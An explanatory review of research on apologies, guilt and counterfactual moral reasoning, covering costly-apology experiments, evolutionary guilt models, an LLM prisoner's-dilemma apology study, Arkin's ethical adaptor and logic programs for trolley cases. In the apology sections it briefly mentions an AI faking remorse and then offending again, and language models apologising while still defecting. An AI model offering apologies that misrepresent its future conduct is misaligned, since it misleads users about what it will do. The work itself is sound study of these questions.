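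### Costly apologies between people

The models treat an apology as a payment, but the victim can also use its cost to judge whether the offender acted on purpose. *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) assumes that someone who did wrong by accident usually values the relationship more than someone who did it on purpose. An apology then distinguishes the two if its cost is between the gain from the wrong and the value of the future relationship. With a gain of 2, a benefit of 1 from each later round and an average of nine rounds to come, the cost must be between 2 and 9.

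The lower limit is higher in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's model than in the agreement model because a cheat who doesn't apologise can keep the whole gain of 2. In the agreement model, the alternative to apologising is cooperating, which lowers the cheat's payoff by only 1.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested the idea in three experiments with Japanese students. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed dictionary late. They rated the friend's apology as more sincere if the friend also treated them to lunch. Because lunch also benefits the victim, the second experiment, with 77 students, used costs that didn't benefit the victim, such as rebooking a flight to apologise sooner. Students also found these apologies more sincere.

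The third experiment used real money. Each of 42 students was told that a partner, who was fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. All received the same message, "I am sorry but I had no choice". Half were told that sending it had been free, and half that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it. Seven of the 21 students who received the free apology sent back a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received the costly one. The sample is small, but this is the more direct test of cost as a signal, because the students gained nothing from the payment.

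*Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) studied the question on a much larger scale, with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The best apology included a coupon for a future trip. Sometimes, particularly when the company apologised repeatedly, an apology was worse than none. The experiment shows that compensation works better than words in a real market, but it does not show whether customers took the coupon as a sign of sincerity or simply liked the discount.

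Free apologies can help restore trust. Ohtsubo and Watanabe discuss three earlier repeated-game experiments with conflicting results. One found that free apologies did little to restore trust. Another found a small benefit, and a larger one for costly apologies. The third found that free apologies helped and that the amount paid made no significant difference. The minimum price in the agreement model therefore does not always apply to people, who may forgive after a free apology simply because they have much to gain from continuing.

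### What can a machine's apology mean?

A chatbot loses nothing by apologising, however often it does so. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on apologies by AI systems published between 2020 and 2023. They describe three functions of an apology: to comfort the victim, to show that the offender accepts the standard it broke, and to explain what went wrong and what to expect in future. They see all three as ways of bringing a system and its user back into alignment.

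The third function requires accuracy but no sacrifice. If a program deletes a file and then explains which one, why, and how to restore it, the explanation is useful even if the program has lost nothing. Harland and colleagues also list twelve components of an apology, including a promise to reform, an offer of repair, and "demonstration", which means following through on both. A user can check whether a system does these things without knowing whether it regrets anything.

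In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like a recorded message on a bank's telephone line. Users can treat a chatbot's words as factual statements by a kind of make-believe, they argue, because pretending that it asserts something can lead them to a truth about the world. The same approach fails for apologies, because pretending that the chatbot apologises only adds to a fiction about it.

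This last step seems too quick to me. The chatbot's future behaviour is also part of the world. If its apologies reliably preceded better behaviour, treating them as apologies would help users predict what it will do, though that reliability would not make them sincere.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether apologies by language models have this predictive value. Han co-wrote the paper, so the study is not independent of the earlier models. In each of 8,640 games, the researchers told two copies of one of four commercial models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise, showed each copy the other's decision, then asked for their next move.

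The models' apologies were not reliable signs of past defection or future cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, yet continued to defect even when its opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, models could add compensation to an apology by taking on part of their opponent's penalty. After one side had defected, compensated apologies led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral.

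The models lost little, in any ordinary sense, by offering even this compensation. The penalties were numbers in a prompt, and the models had not played the round they were apologising for. The game ended after the next move, and the compensation did not affect its payoffs. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a description of a costly apology, but it cannot show whether a real loss would make their apologies more reliable.

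In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock asks what could count as a verifiable loss for an AI, apart from paying money. She warns that a system whose workings nobody can inspect might fake remorse and then offend again. In the evolutionary models, the loss attached to an apology works because it lowers the payoff that determines whether other agents copy a strategy. An apology could work the same way for a machine if the machine's training or continued use depended on what it lost by apologizing.

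With today's chatbots, the company is more likely to pay, as Uber did for its late rides. This gives the company a reason to improve the system, but the chatbot's apology is at most a message on the company's behalf. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) sets out the objection that robot apologies may lead people to assign responsibility wrongly. For example, a customer who accepts the chatbot's apology might stop asking the company for a refund.

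## Can guilt be programmed, and when does it pay?

In the models of apology, agents compensate their partners for broken agreements, but nothing inside the agents corresponds to guilt. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) makes guilt part of an agent's strategy. Its agents have no prior agreement. A guilty agent gives up some of its payoff, which represents self-punishment or an apology, and nobody receives what it gives up. Guilt of this kind can spread through a population if agents act on it only towards partners who cooperate or show guilt themselves, but agents that act on it regardless of their partner's behaviour die out.

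### A counter and a threshold

Each agent has a counter, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong, which in this model means defecting. When g reaches the agent's guilt threshold, G, the agent incurs a guilt cost, γ, which lowers the counter by 1. The agent may also switch from defection to cooperation.

Pereira and colleagues begin with the two extreme values of the guilt threshold G. An agent with an infinite G never feels guilty, while one with G = 0 feels guilty after a single defection. This gives five strategies.

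| Strategy | Threshold G | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | infinite | Always cooperates |
| Plain defector | infinite | Always defects and never pays |
| Emotional cooperator | 0 | Always cooperates, so never has to pay |
| Unreformed defector | 0 | Defects and pays in every round |
| Reforming defector | 0 | Defects once, pays, then cooperates |

Agents never make mistakes in this model, so the emotional cooperator has nothing to feel guilty about and behaves exactly like the unemotional one. Pereira and Lopes give guilt two roles, and the model leaves out one of them, deterring wrongdoing in advance, because someone who stays honest for fear of guilt looks the same as someone who was never tempted. The model tests only guilt felt after wrongdoing, in an agent that begins every relationship by defecting on purpose.

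### Why unconditional guilt fails

Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1. Two reforming defectors both get 0 in the first round. Each then loses γ, and they cooperate for the remaining nine rounds, so each ends with 9 − γ.

If a reforming defector meets a plain defector, it again gets 0 in the first round and loses γ. It then cooperates for nine rounds while its partner keeps defecting, so it ends with −9 − γ and the plain defector ends with 18.

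In a well-mixed population, where any two agents are equally likely to meet, plain defectors outcompete reforming defectors. If the population is half of each, reforming defectors average −γ per game and plain defectors average 9. Plain defectors also do better when they are rare, because they get 18 from each reforming defector they meet, while reforming defectors get only 9 − γ from each other. In this version of the model, the population consists of plain defectors practically all the time, whatever the value of γ.

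Pereira and colleagues then change the condition for feeling guilty. In the second version, an agent has social guilt, which it feels only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt after defecting. Against a partner that defects without showing guilt, it takes no penalty and keeps defecting, so both get 0. The table shows what a reforming defector earns over ten rounds with each kind of guilt.

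| Partner | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Another of its kind | 9 − γ | 9 − γ |
| Plain defector | −9 − γ | 0 |
| Unreformed defector | −9 − γ | −9 − γ |
| Either kind of cooperator | 11 − γ | 11 − γ |

A lone agent with social guilt now does as well as the plain defectors around it, and two such agents gain by meeting each other. Agents with social guilt are risk-dominant over plain defectors if γ is less than 9.

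Social guilt gives no protection against unreformed defectors, who pay γ after every defection and never change. The reforming defector accepts each payment as a sign of guilt and keeps cooperating. Only the price limits the damage. An unreformed defector gets 18 − 10γ from a reforming one, and Pereira and colleagues show that reforming defectors are risk-dominant over unreformed ones when γ is greater than c, which is 1 here. In general, with Ω rounds, the cost of guilt has to satisfy

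c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

The lower limit is close to the minimum price of an apology in the agreement model, and for the same reason.

### How much should guilt cost?

The condition allows any γ between 1 and 9, but guilt succeeds in a much smaller range. The table shows the percentage of time that a population of 100 agents spends with each strategy when guilt is social and β is 1. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

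| Guilt cost γ | Reforming defector | Plain defector | Unreformed defector | Both kinds of cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 67% | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With b = 2, reforming defectors are the most common strategy only when γ is between about 1 and 1.5. With b = 4, the range extends to about 5.

The narrow range is due to unconditional cooperators. A cooperator gets 8 from a reforming defector, while two reforming defectors get 9 − γ each, so cooperators do better whenever γ is above 1. They spread, and plain defectors then exploit them. This happens more often as γ rises. At γ = 2, the model's payoffs imply that the population consists of reforming defectors only about 23 per cent of the time and of plain defectors 70 per cent, although reforming defectors are still risk-dominant over both kinds of defector.

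The shares also depend on which strategies the model includes. Two of the five are cooperators that behave identically, which doubles the chance that a mutant is a cooperator. If the model included only one of them, the share of reforming defectors at γ = 1.1 would be about 81 per cent instead of 67.

### A higher threshold

With G = 1, an agent can defect once without consequences. It loses γ points after its second defection and cooperates from the third round on. Two such agents get 8 − γ each, less than they would with G = 0. But an unconditional cooperator who meets one of them is now exploited twice and ends with 6. At γ = 1.1, that is less than the 6.9 that two agents with guilt each get when they meet, so cooperators can no longer spread.

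The model's payoffs imply that the population then consists of agents with G = 1 nearly all the time. These agents cooperate in eight rounds out of ten, so the overall rate of cooperation is about 80 per cent, compared with about 64 per cent when G = 0.

Raising the threshold further mainly delays cooperation. It also narrows the range of workable costs, because the upper limit on γ falls to (Ω − G − 1)(b − c), or 4 when G = 5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the best threshold for cooperation is the lowest one that brings reforming defectors close to their highest frequency.

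A population can therefore cooperate more when its members are slower to feel guilty, because such agents succeed by exploiting unconditional cooperators for longer, much as the corpus-based intention recogniser does.

### The cost of reading a partner

An agent with social guilt must find out whether its partner feels guilty. In the 2017 model, doing so doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), which first appeared as *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), deducts an amount γₛ for it and also puts agents with social and non-social guilt into the same population. An agent with social guilt loses γₛ once in a game with a cooperator or another reforming defector, but in every round against a plain defector. All guilt thresholds are either 0 or infinite.

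Over ten rounds, two reforming defectors with social guilt now get 9 − γ − γₛ each, and one that meets a plain defector gets −10γₛ. With b = 2 and c = 1, they are risk-dominant over plain defectors if

γ + 11γₛ < 9.

If γ is 1, the cost of reading a partner must be less than 0.73.

Here, the two kinds of reforming defector behave the same way when they meet, but the non-social one has a higher payoff because it doesn't lose γₛ. Non-social guilt therefore displaces social guilt, plain defectors displace non-social guilt, and social guilt can then displace plain defectors, restarting the cycle.

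The payoffs imply that at γ = 1.1 a well-mixed population spends about 71 per cent of its time with social guilt if γₛ, the cost of reading a partner, is zero, but only about 38 per cent if it is 0.1. The share falls mainly because the first few agents with social guilt lose a little in every round against the defectors around them. Non-social guilt hardly ever takes hold in either case.

### Guilt in networks

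People mostly interact with a limited circle of others. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated this with two kinds of network, in which agents play with their neighbours and copy only them.

- **Square lattice:** 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has four neighbours.
- **Scale-free network:** 1,000 agents with four links each on average, but very unequally distributed. New agents tend to link to those who already have many links, which produces a few highly connected hubs.

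Each simulation began with six equally likely strategies and ran for a million steps. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged the results over the last 100,000 steps of each run, with 30 runs for the lattice and 200 for the scale-free networks.

On the lattice with b = 2, social guilt dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8 when γₛ was 0 or 0.1. That is nearly the whole range the risk-dominance condition allows, whereas in a well-mixed population guilt succeeds in only a small part of it. Non-social guilt also survived on the lattice at some intermediate costs. In scale-free networks with b = 4, non-social guilt became fairly common at every guilt cost tested, and cooperation was higher than on the lattice.

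A simple case shows how clustering helps. A straight border on the lattice separates reforming defectors with non-social guilt from plain defectors. Every agent at the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other. With γ = 1, their totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agent at the border | 14 | 68 |
| Plain defector at the border | 18 | 36 |

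With b = 4, the guilty agent loses 10 to the defector but earns 26 from each of its three other neighbours. The defector earns 36 from the guilty agent and nothing from anyone else, so it will probably copy the guilty agent, and the cluster will grow. In a well-mixed population with equal numbers of both, however, the guilty agent would average 8 per game and the defector 18.

With b = 2, the defector earns more even at the border, so agents with non-social guilt need other protection. Agents with social guilt can protect them, because plain defectors get nothing from agents with social guilt. If all its neighbours have social guilt, an agent with non-social guilt is safe without giving up any payoff to read others. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore explain that agents with non-social guilt survive by clustering with other guilt-prone agents.

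Guilt does not explain all the cooperation in these simulations, because clustering on networks protects unconditional cooperators too. On the lattice with b = 4, unconditional cooperation was the dominant strategy over a wide range of costs.

### Guilt without blind trust

In a well-mixed population, an agent with non-social guilt fails because, after its first defection, it takes a guilt penalty of γ and then cooperates for the rest of the game regardless of how its partner behaves. This cooperation is far more damaging than the penalty, lowering the agent's payoff by 9 against a plain defector.

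An agent could do the first without the second. Suppose that it defects in round one, pays γ whatever its partner feels, and then plays tit-for-tat, without counting retaliation as a wrong. With its own kind, it still gets 9 − γ. Against a plain defector, it loses γ and then 1 more in the second round, after which it stops cooperating. The defector gets 2. This strategy is risk-dominant over plain defectors if

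(9 − γ) + (−1 − γ) > 2,

which means that γ must be less than 3. Unconditional guilt can therefore hold its own against defectors without a network, provided that the agent's trust is conditional. Neither of the two studies includes such a strategy.

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) supports this with an independent model of agents that play grim trigger but sometimes defect by accident. A guilt-prone agent apologises after its own defection, which lowers its payoff, and forgives a partner who apologises. It feels guilty whether or not its partner is guilt-prone, but it stops cooperating with anyone who defects without apologising.

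Its main rivals are fakers, who always defect and apologise. The partner believes a faker's apology with probability p. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player in every round. Games last 20 rounds on average, and one move in a hundred is a mistake.

Rosenstock and O’Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting populations and counted how often guilt-prone agents took over. Plain defectors took over in the other simulations. When fake apologies succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt evolved most often if apologising reduced an agent's payoff by 0.4. At 90 per cent, the best reduction was 0.2. When fake apologies succeeded less often than that, any reduction made guilt less likely to evolve.

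These costs are well below the minimum of 1 in the threshold model. Agents in that model accept every payment as proof of guilt and cannot detect false remorse.

The evidence that guilt is beneficial is still conditional. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, whether guilt evolves depends on where the population starts, because a population of plain defectors is also stable, and so is one of ordinary grim-trigger players unless apologies are free.

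### Guilt as letting others down

Economists formalize guilt differently, as the loss a person feels from disappointing someone. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) uses psychological game theory, which extends ordinary game theory by letting a player's payoff depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions. A player with "simple guilt" dislikes letting others down, while one with "guilt from blame" dislikes others thinking that he intended to let them down.

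A basic two-player version of simple guilt is

utility = own payoff − θ × (what the partner expected − what the partner got),

where θ is the player's sensitivity to guilt. The bracket counts as zero if the partner got at least as much as expected.

If the partner in a single round of the donation game believes the player will cooperate with probability q, the partner expects to receive qb. Defecting saves the player c but disappoints the partner by qb, so a guilt-averse player cooperates if θqb is greater than c. With b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 1, q must be above one half. The player cannot observe q and has to rely on a belief about what the partner believes.

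Two guilt-averse players can cooperate in a single round without either feeling guilt. If both expect cooperation, the prospect of guilt keeps them from defecting. If both expect defection, they defect, since neither would disappoint the other. Guilt aversion thus makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble the stag hunt.

The economists' formula captures guilt's role as a deterrent, which the threshold model leaves out. In the formula, the cost of guilt is a feeling that affects the player's own choice, whereas in the threshold model the cost, γ, lowers the payoff that other agents compare when deciding whom to copy. The formula predicts what a guilt-prone person will do, while the threshold model predicts whether guilt-prone agents will become common.

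Pereira and colleagues criticise an earlier model, which put guilt aversion into a player's utility, for ignoring guilt's social role. The criticism doesn't apply well to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's work, in which players feel guilty only because of what others expect. A more serious problem is that low expectations excuse bad behaviour. If the cook in Frank's restaurant already expected the manager to steal everything, the manager would have no reason to feel simple guilt about doing so.

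Experiments give guilt aversion mixed support. People who believe that others expect more of them tend to be more generous, as the theory predicts. But this may also be because generous people assume that everyone expects generosity. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, separated the two explanations by telling participants what the recipients really expected. The correlation between expectations and generosity then fell almost to zero.

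That result counts against one definition of guilt, not against guilt as a motive. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people were more generous when they knew their actions could harm others. The effect seemed to come from guilt rather than concern about being judged. This fits a definition of guilt based on harm better than one based on blame, which depends on what others think of the person.

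### The ethical adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin programmed guilt for a more practical purpose. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, describe a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour while it operates. They illustrate it with military robots, but believe the method would also suit other work, such as caring for old people.

Barker's *Robotic Guilt* describes a program that compares a weapon's expected destruction with the destruction it caused. If the difference is too great, the robot's guilt level reaches a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon. According to Moral Machines' *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), civilian casualties and damage to civilian property raise the level. As it rises, the robot may choose weapons with less risk of collateral damage or refuse to fight. Arkin also considered remorse, compassion and shame, but chose guilt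 because it involves condemning specific behaviour and leads to constructive change.

Suppose a robot expects a missile to damage one house, but the missile damages four. The robot has misjudged either the weapon or the situation, and it could easily make the same mistake again. Withdrawing that type of missile from use is a sensible precaution whether or not a machine can feel anything.

If guilt depended only on the difference between expected and actual damage, an attack that destroyed exactly as many homes as the robot had predicted would produce none. Preventing such attacks requires rules that apply before the robot fires, which Arkin's robots also have. In one hypothetical case, a robot aims at enemy soldiers but holds its fire because they are attending a funeral, where an attack would violate international law.

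Pereira and colleagues cite the adaptor as a forerunner of their own threshold, but the consequences of reaching the threshold differ. Arkin's robot loses options, while their agents lose payoff. The robot's guilt lasts because an engineer built it in, so the robot doesn't need a higher payoff than its rivals to keep it. The argument against unconditional guilt in a well-mixed population therefore doesn't apply, and a designer can make a robot respond to every civilian death whether or not the enemy feels regret. Competition could still matter indirectly if commanders came to prefer robots that never refuse to fire.

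### Does guilt depend on the partner?

Social guilt is odd because an agent can treat two partners the same way and feel guilty towards only one of them. Suppose it defects in the first round against two partners, who both defect too. If only one of them then punishes itself for defecting, the agent feels guilty towards that partner but not the other.

People don't usually describe guilt this way. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* notes that participants in clinical and empirical studies often report guilt about specific past actions that violated a standard and for which they take responsibility. Pereira, Han and colleagues, in *Guilt for Non-Humans*, had themselves tied guilt to the actual harm an agent does to others. An agent can harm a partner who shows no remorse just as much as one who does.

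Pereira and colleagues defend the condition by pointing to war, where the other side also intends harm. They add that, according to appraisal theories in psychology, an emotion reflects the relation between a person and the environment, so guilt naturally depends on the partner. Cimpeanu and colleagues partly accept the objection. They describe non-social guilt as suffering because one has done something bad to another person, and social guilt as "more akin to a norm".

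The example of war supports a different condition from the one in the model. A soldier who shoots an attacker may have nothing to feel guilty about because he was defending himself. This depends on what the attacker was doing, so it would not change if the attacker later repented. In the model, two reforming defectors set out to exploit each other in the first round. By the same reasoning, neither should feel guilty, yet each does because the other does.

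The rule is also circular. If each agent feels guilty only when the other does, the rule is satisfied whether both feel guilty or neither does. The payoffs are calculated as if both feel guilty. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* suggests that agents could look for telltale signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact, but one of them would have to show the sign first.

O'Connor points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that these games contain players, strategies and payoffs but no emotions. A modeller can call a strategy guilt only because it resembles what guilty people do. Giving up some payoff after wronging another player, and then behaving better, resembles guilt fairly well. Giving it up only if the other side does too is more like a signal that two strangers use to identify each other as future cooperators. Rosenstock and O'Connor similarly liken their own strategy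 to a "secret handshake".

The condition makes more sense as a rule about trust. An agent has good reason to stop cooperating with a partner who defects and shows no remorse, but it can still regret its own defection. In the restaurant, a manager who has cheated a dishonest cook can feel guilty, repay the money and still refuse to work with the cook again.

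## How does counterfactual reasoning enter moral judgement and learning?

The guilt-prone agents of the previous section count their defections but never work out what difference each one made. Counterfactual reasoning makes this possible by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Programs that model a single agent use it to judge whether an act is permissible, and agents in a population model use it to find out which choice would have earned more.

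### Changing one fact and recomputing the rest

An ordinary if-then rule cannot determine whether a counterfactual is true. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. After a storm with lightning, both "if there had been no lightning, there would have been no fire" and "if there had been no lightning, there would have been a fire" would therefore count as true.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a procedure with three steps: infer the background facts from what was observed, change the one fact in question, and recompute the result. Pearl's version works with probabilities. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2017), in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, leave the probabilities out, because people do not calculate them when they make moral decisions and often have none to use. Their program consists of causal rules. For a forest fire, these are:

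- A barbecue and dry leaves cause a fire.
- Without a barbecue, lightning causes a fire if there are dry leaves and they lie on the ground.
- A storm causes lightning.
- A storm blows leaves to the ground.
- The leaves are dry.

Suppose someone has observed lightning, leaves on the ground and a fire. To test whether the fire would have happened without the lightning, the program follows Pearl's steps.

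1. **Infer:** it looks for facts that would explain the observations and that no rule explains in turn. A storm without a barbecue is enough.
2. **Change:** it switches the lightning off, overriding the rule that storms cause lightning. The storm stays, so the leaves are still on the ground.
3. **Recompute:** no rule now produces a fire, so the counterfactual is true.

Pereira and Saptawijaya built a working system, QUALM, that reasons about counterfactuals without deleting any rules. It inserts the hypothetical change at a moment between the observed past and the present, and can cancel it afterwards to restore the real facts.

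The answer depends on the explanation chosen in the first step. The observations also fit a storm and a barbecue together, and in that case the forest would have burned even without the lightning. Pereira and Saptawijaya let the programmer add preferences between explanations, such as favouring the one with the fewest assumptions.

Someone also has to choose which counterfactual to evaluate, since the program doesn't. After a bad outcome, people tend to imagine away whatever was abnormal, so they think "if only there had been no lightning" rather than "if only the leaves had been damp". The program can evaluate either one equally well.

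### Side effects and means

The moral principle that Pereira and Saptawijaya test in this way is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It permits an act that does harm as a side effect of achieving something good, but forbids using the harm as a means to the good. To tell the two apart, they evaluate this counterfactual:

If the harm had not happened, the goal would not have been achieved.

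If it is true, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible. If it is false, the harm was a side effect.

The best-known examples are the trolley cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the lever case, an agent can divert it to a side track where there is one man. Under the causal rules, diverting the trolley saves the five and, if a man is on the side track, kills him. After the agent pulls the lever, the program infers that action from the outcome, sets the man's death to false, and recomputes. The trolley is still on the side track, so the five still survive. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine permits pulling the lever.

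In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. If the program keeps the push but switches off the man's collision with the trolley, the five die. The harm to the man is therefore a means of saving them, so the doctrine forbids the push.

Pereira and Saptawijaya apply the same test to two ways of ending a war. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. A tactical bomber ends the war by destroying a military target, but also kills the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilians had survived, the terror bombing would not have ended the war, but the tactical bombing still would have. The doctrine therefore forbids the terror bombing and permits the tactical bombing.

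The loop case is harder. The side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of a heavy man sitting on it will stop the trolley. If the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died, so the harm counts as a means under the test. But most moral philosophers think diverting the trolley is permissible here, and so did 56 per cent of participants in a psychological study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite.

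The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for this. It forbids acting *in order that* a harm occurs but may allow acting *because* it will occur. To capture the distinction, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man onto the track, the trolley would not have hit him. This counterfactual is false in the loop case because the man was already on the track, so the program permits the diversion. In a variant where the agent also pushes him onto the loop, the counterfactual is true and the program forbids the act.

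This gives the verdicts Kamm wants, but the program checks whether the agent put the man on the track, whereas her distinction concerns the agent's reason for acting. An agent who diverted the trolley in order to hit a man already sitting there would pass the check.

### A second group's model

Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018), a separate group, reach the same verdicts on the lever and loop cases with a different kind of logic program in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*. They simulate each case step by step, with two people on the main track instead of five. Their counterfactual is also slightly different. They clear the side track before the trolley arrives, rather than supposing that the man does not die, and check whether diverting the trolley would still save the two. Their results for three principles are as follows.

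| Principle | Lever | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Triple effect | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Fewest deaths | permitted | permitted | permitted |

For the footbridge case, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues write into the program that throwing the man down is an intentional direct killing, and that such killings are not allowed. They point out that his death is a direct effect of the throw, whereas in the loop case the death follows only indirectly from changing the switch. The verdict is reasonable, but the programmers supplied the judgement behind it instead of deriving it from a counterfactual test.

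Other programs apply the doctrine of double effect and reach the standard verdicts without evaluating counterfactuals. Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier trolley models listed the forbidden consequences in advance and rejected any act that led to one. The two researchers later criticised this approach because it only works if the programmer describes each case in enough detail for the prohibition to apply. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia also modelled the trolley problem and double effect as a logic program, combining a causal model with a formal language for events. The counterfactual test has the advantage that the programmer describes what causes what, and the program works out whether the harm was a means.

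### Where the test goes wrong

The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose two allied countries each bomb civilians, and either bombing alone would frighten the enemy into surrender. If the first country's victims had survived, the second country's bombing would still have ended the war. The test therefore treats the first country's killings as a side effect. By the same reasoning, it treats the second country's killings as a side effect too, so it permits two terror bombings that the doctrine forbids.

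Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss two allies who plan a terror bombing together. The deaths caused by either country would be enough to end the war, so it would still have ended if only one country's victims had survived. They avoid this problem by treating the allies as one agent and supposing that neither country's victims had died. The war would then have continued, so the program classifies the bombing as impermissible. This works when the countries act jointly, but it is harder to justify if each acts without knowing about the other. Someone must also notice that there are two sufficient causes before writing the counterfactual question.

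The verdict can also depend on how the harm is described. In the loop case, the trolley has to hit the man to save the five, but he doesn't have to die. If the program represents the collision and the death separately, removing the death leaves the collision in place and the five still survive, so the killing counts as a side effect. The same reasoning would excuse pushing the man off the footbridge. Pereira and Saptawijaya get the expected verdict because they count the collision itself as the harm.

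The counterfactual test also lacks a proportionality condition. If an agent diverted the trolley from five people to a track with ten, the ten deaths would still be a side effect, so the test alone would permit it. The usual doctrine requires the good to outweigh the harm. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues include such a condition by permitting the switch only if it also leads to fewer deaths.

### Intention and degrees of blame

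*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) also builds on Pearl's work, but its definitions include what the agent wants and how likely each outcome is. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, the agent would have had no reason to act.

Suppose an agent in the lever case values each death at −1. Pulling the lever kills one man, for a value of −1. If the five were certain to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would give 0, so the agent would no longer pull it. It therefore intends to save the five. If instead only the man's death were certain, leaving the lever alone would mean six deaths and a value of −6, so the agent would still pull it and therefore does not intend his death.

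Now suppose that the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever still gives −1. If only the five were certain to survive, doing nothing would lead to ten deaths, and if only the man were certain to die, it would lead to six. The agent loses its reason to pull the lever only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends both. The causal rules for the trolley have not changed, and a program whose only stated goal was to save the five would still class the man's death as a side effect. Under the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, his death is intended because the definition depends on the agent's aims.

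Considering outcomes together also handles agents who have two sufficient motives. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. If only one of them were sure to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would count neither as intended. The definition counts both as intended because Louis would give up his plan only if both deaths were guaranteed.

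A cause can likewise be a combination of events, provided that every event in it is needed. In the example of the two allied countries, the two sets of killings together caused the surrender, and each is part of the cause. If a backup cause did not act, the definition holds that fact fixed. For example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken anyway, because Billy would have thrown. But Billy did not throw, and with that held fixed, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

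Blame is a matter of degree and depends on how much the agent could have lowered the probability of a particular outcome. If the alternative would have cost the agent more than what it did, the degree of blame is

(probability with the act − probability with the alternative) × (N − extra cost) / N.

A negative difference in probability counts as zero. If several alternatives were available, the blame is the highest result among them. N must be larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less the cost excuses the agent.

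In the paper's example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth has a 0.2 probability of dying. Ignoring costs, if the agent does nothing, its degree of blame is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 1 − 1 = 0 for each of the others. If pulling the lever would have cost the agent 3 and N is 10, its blame for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

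The probabilities used to judge an agent can differ from the agent's own. A drunk driver may honestly believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may prescribe a dangerous drug because he never read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the driver and the doctor by the probabilities each should have believed.

An agent can be to blame for an outcome without intending it. In the original lever case, an agent who diverts the trolley has a degree of blame of 1 for the man's death, because the man would certainly have lived otherwise, but the agent does not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep cause, blame and intention separate because it is unclear how to combine them into one judgement of responsibility.

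Experiments they cite suggest that people do consider the value of outcomes. Participants were more likely to judge pulling the lever permissible when more people were on the main track. They were also more likely to do so when the one person on that track was the agent's brother rather than a stranger.

Whether the agent counts as intending a harm still depends on the choice of variables. In the loop case, if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

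### Blame without a difference

Blame is most problematic when the outcome would have happened anyway. In a version of Frankfurt's case, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Although Jones causes the death and intends it, his degree of blame is only 0.1 if Black had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and zero if Black was certain to succeed.

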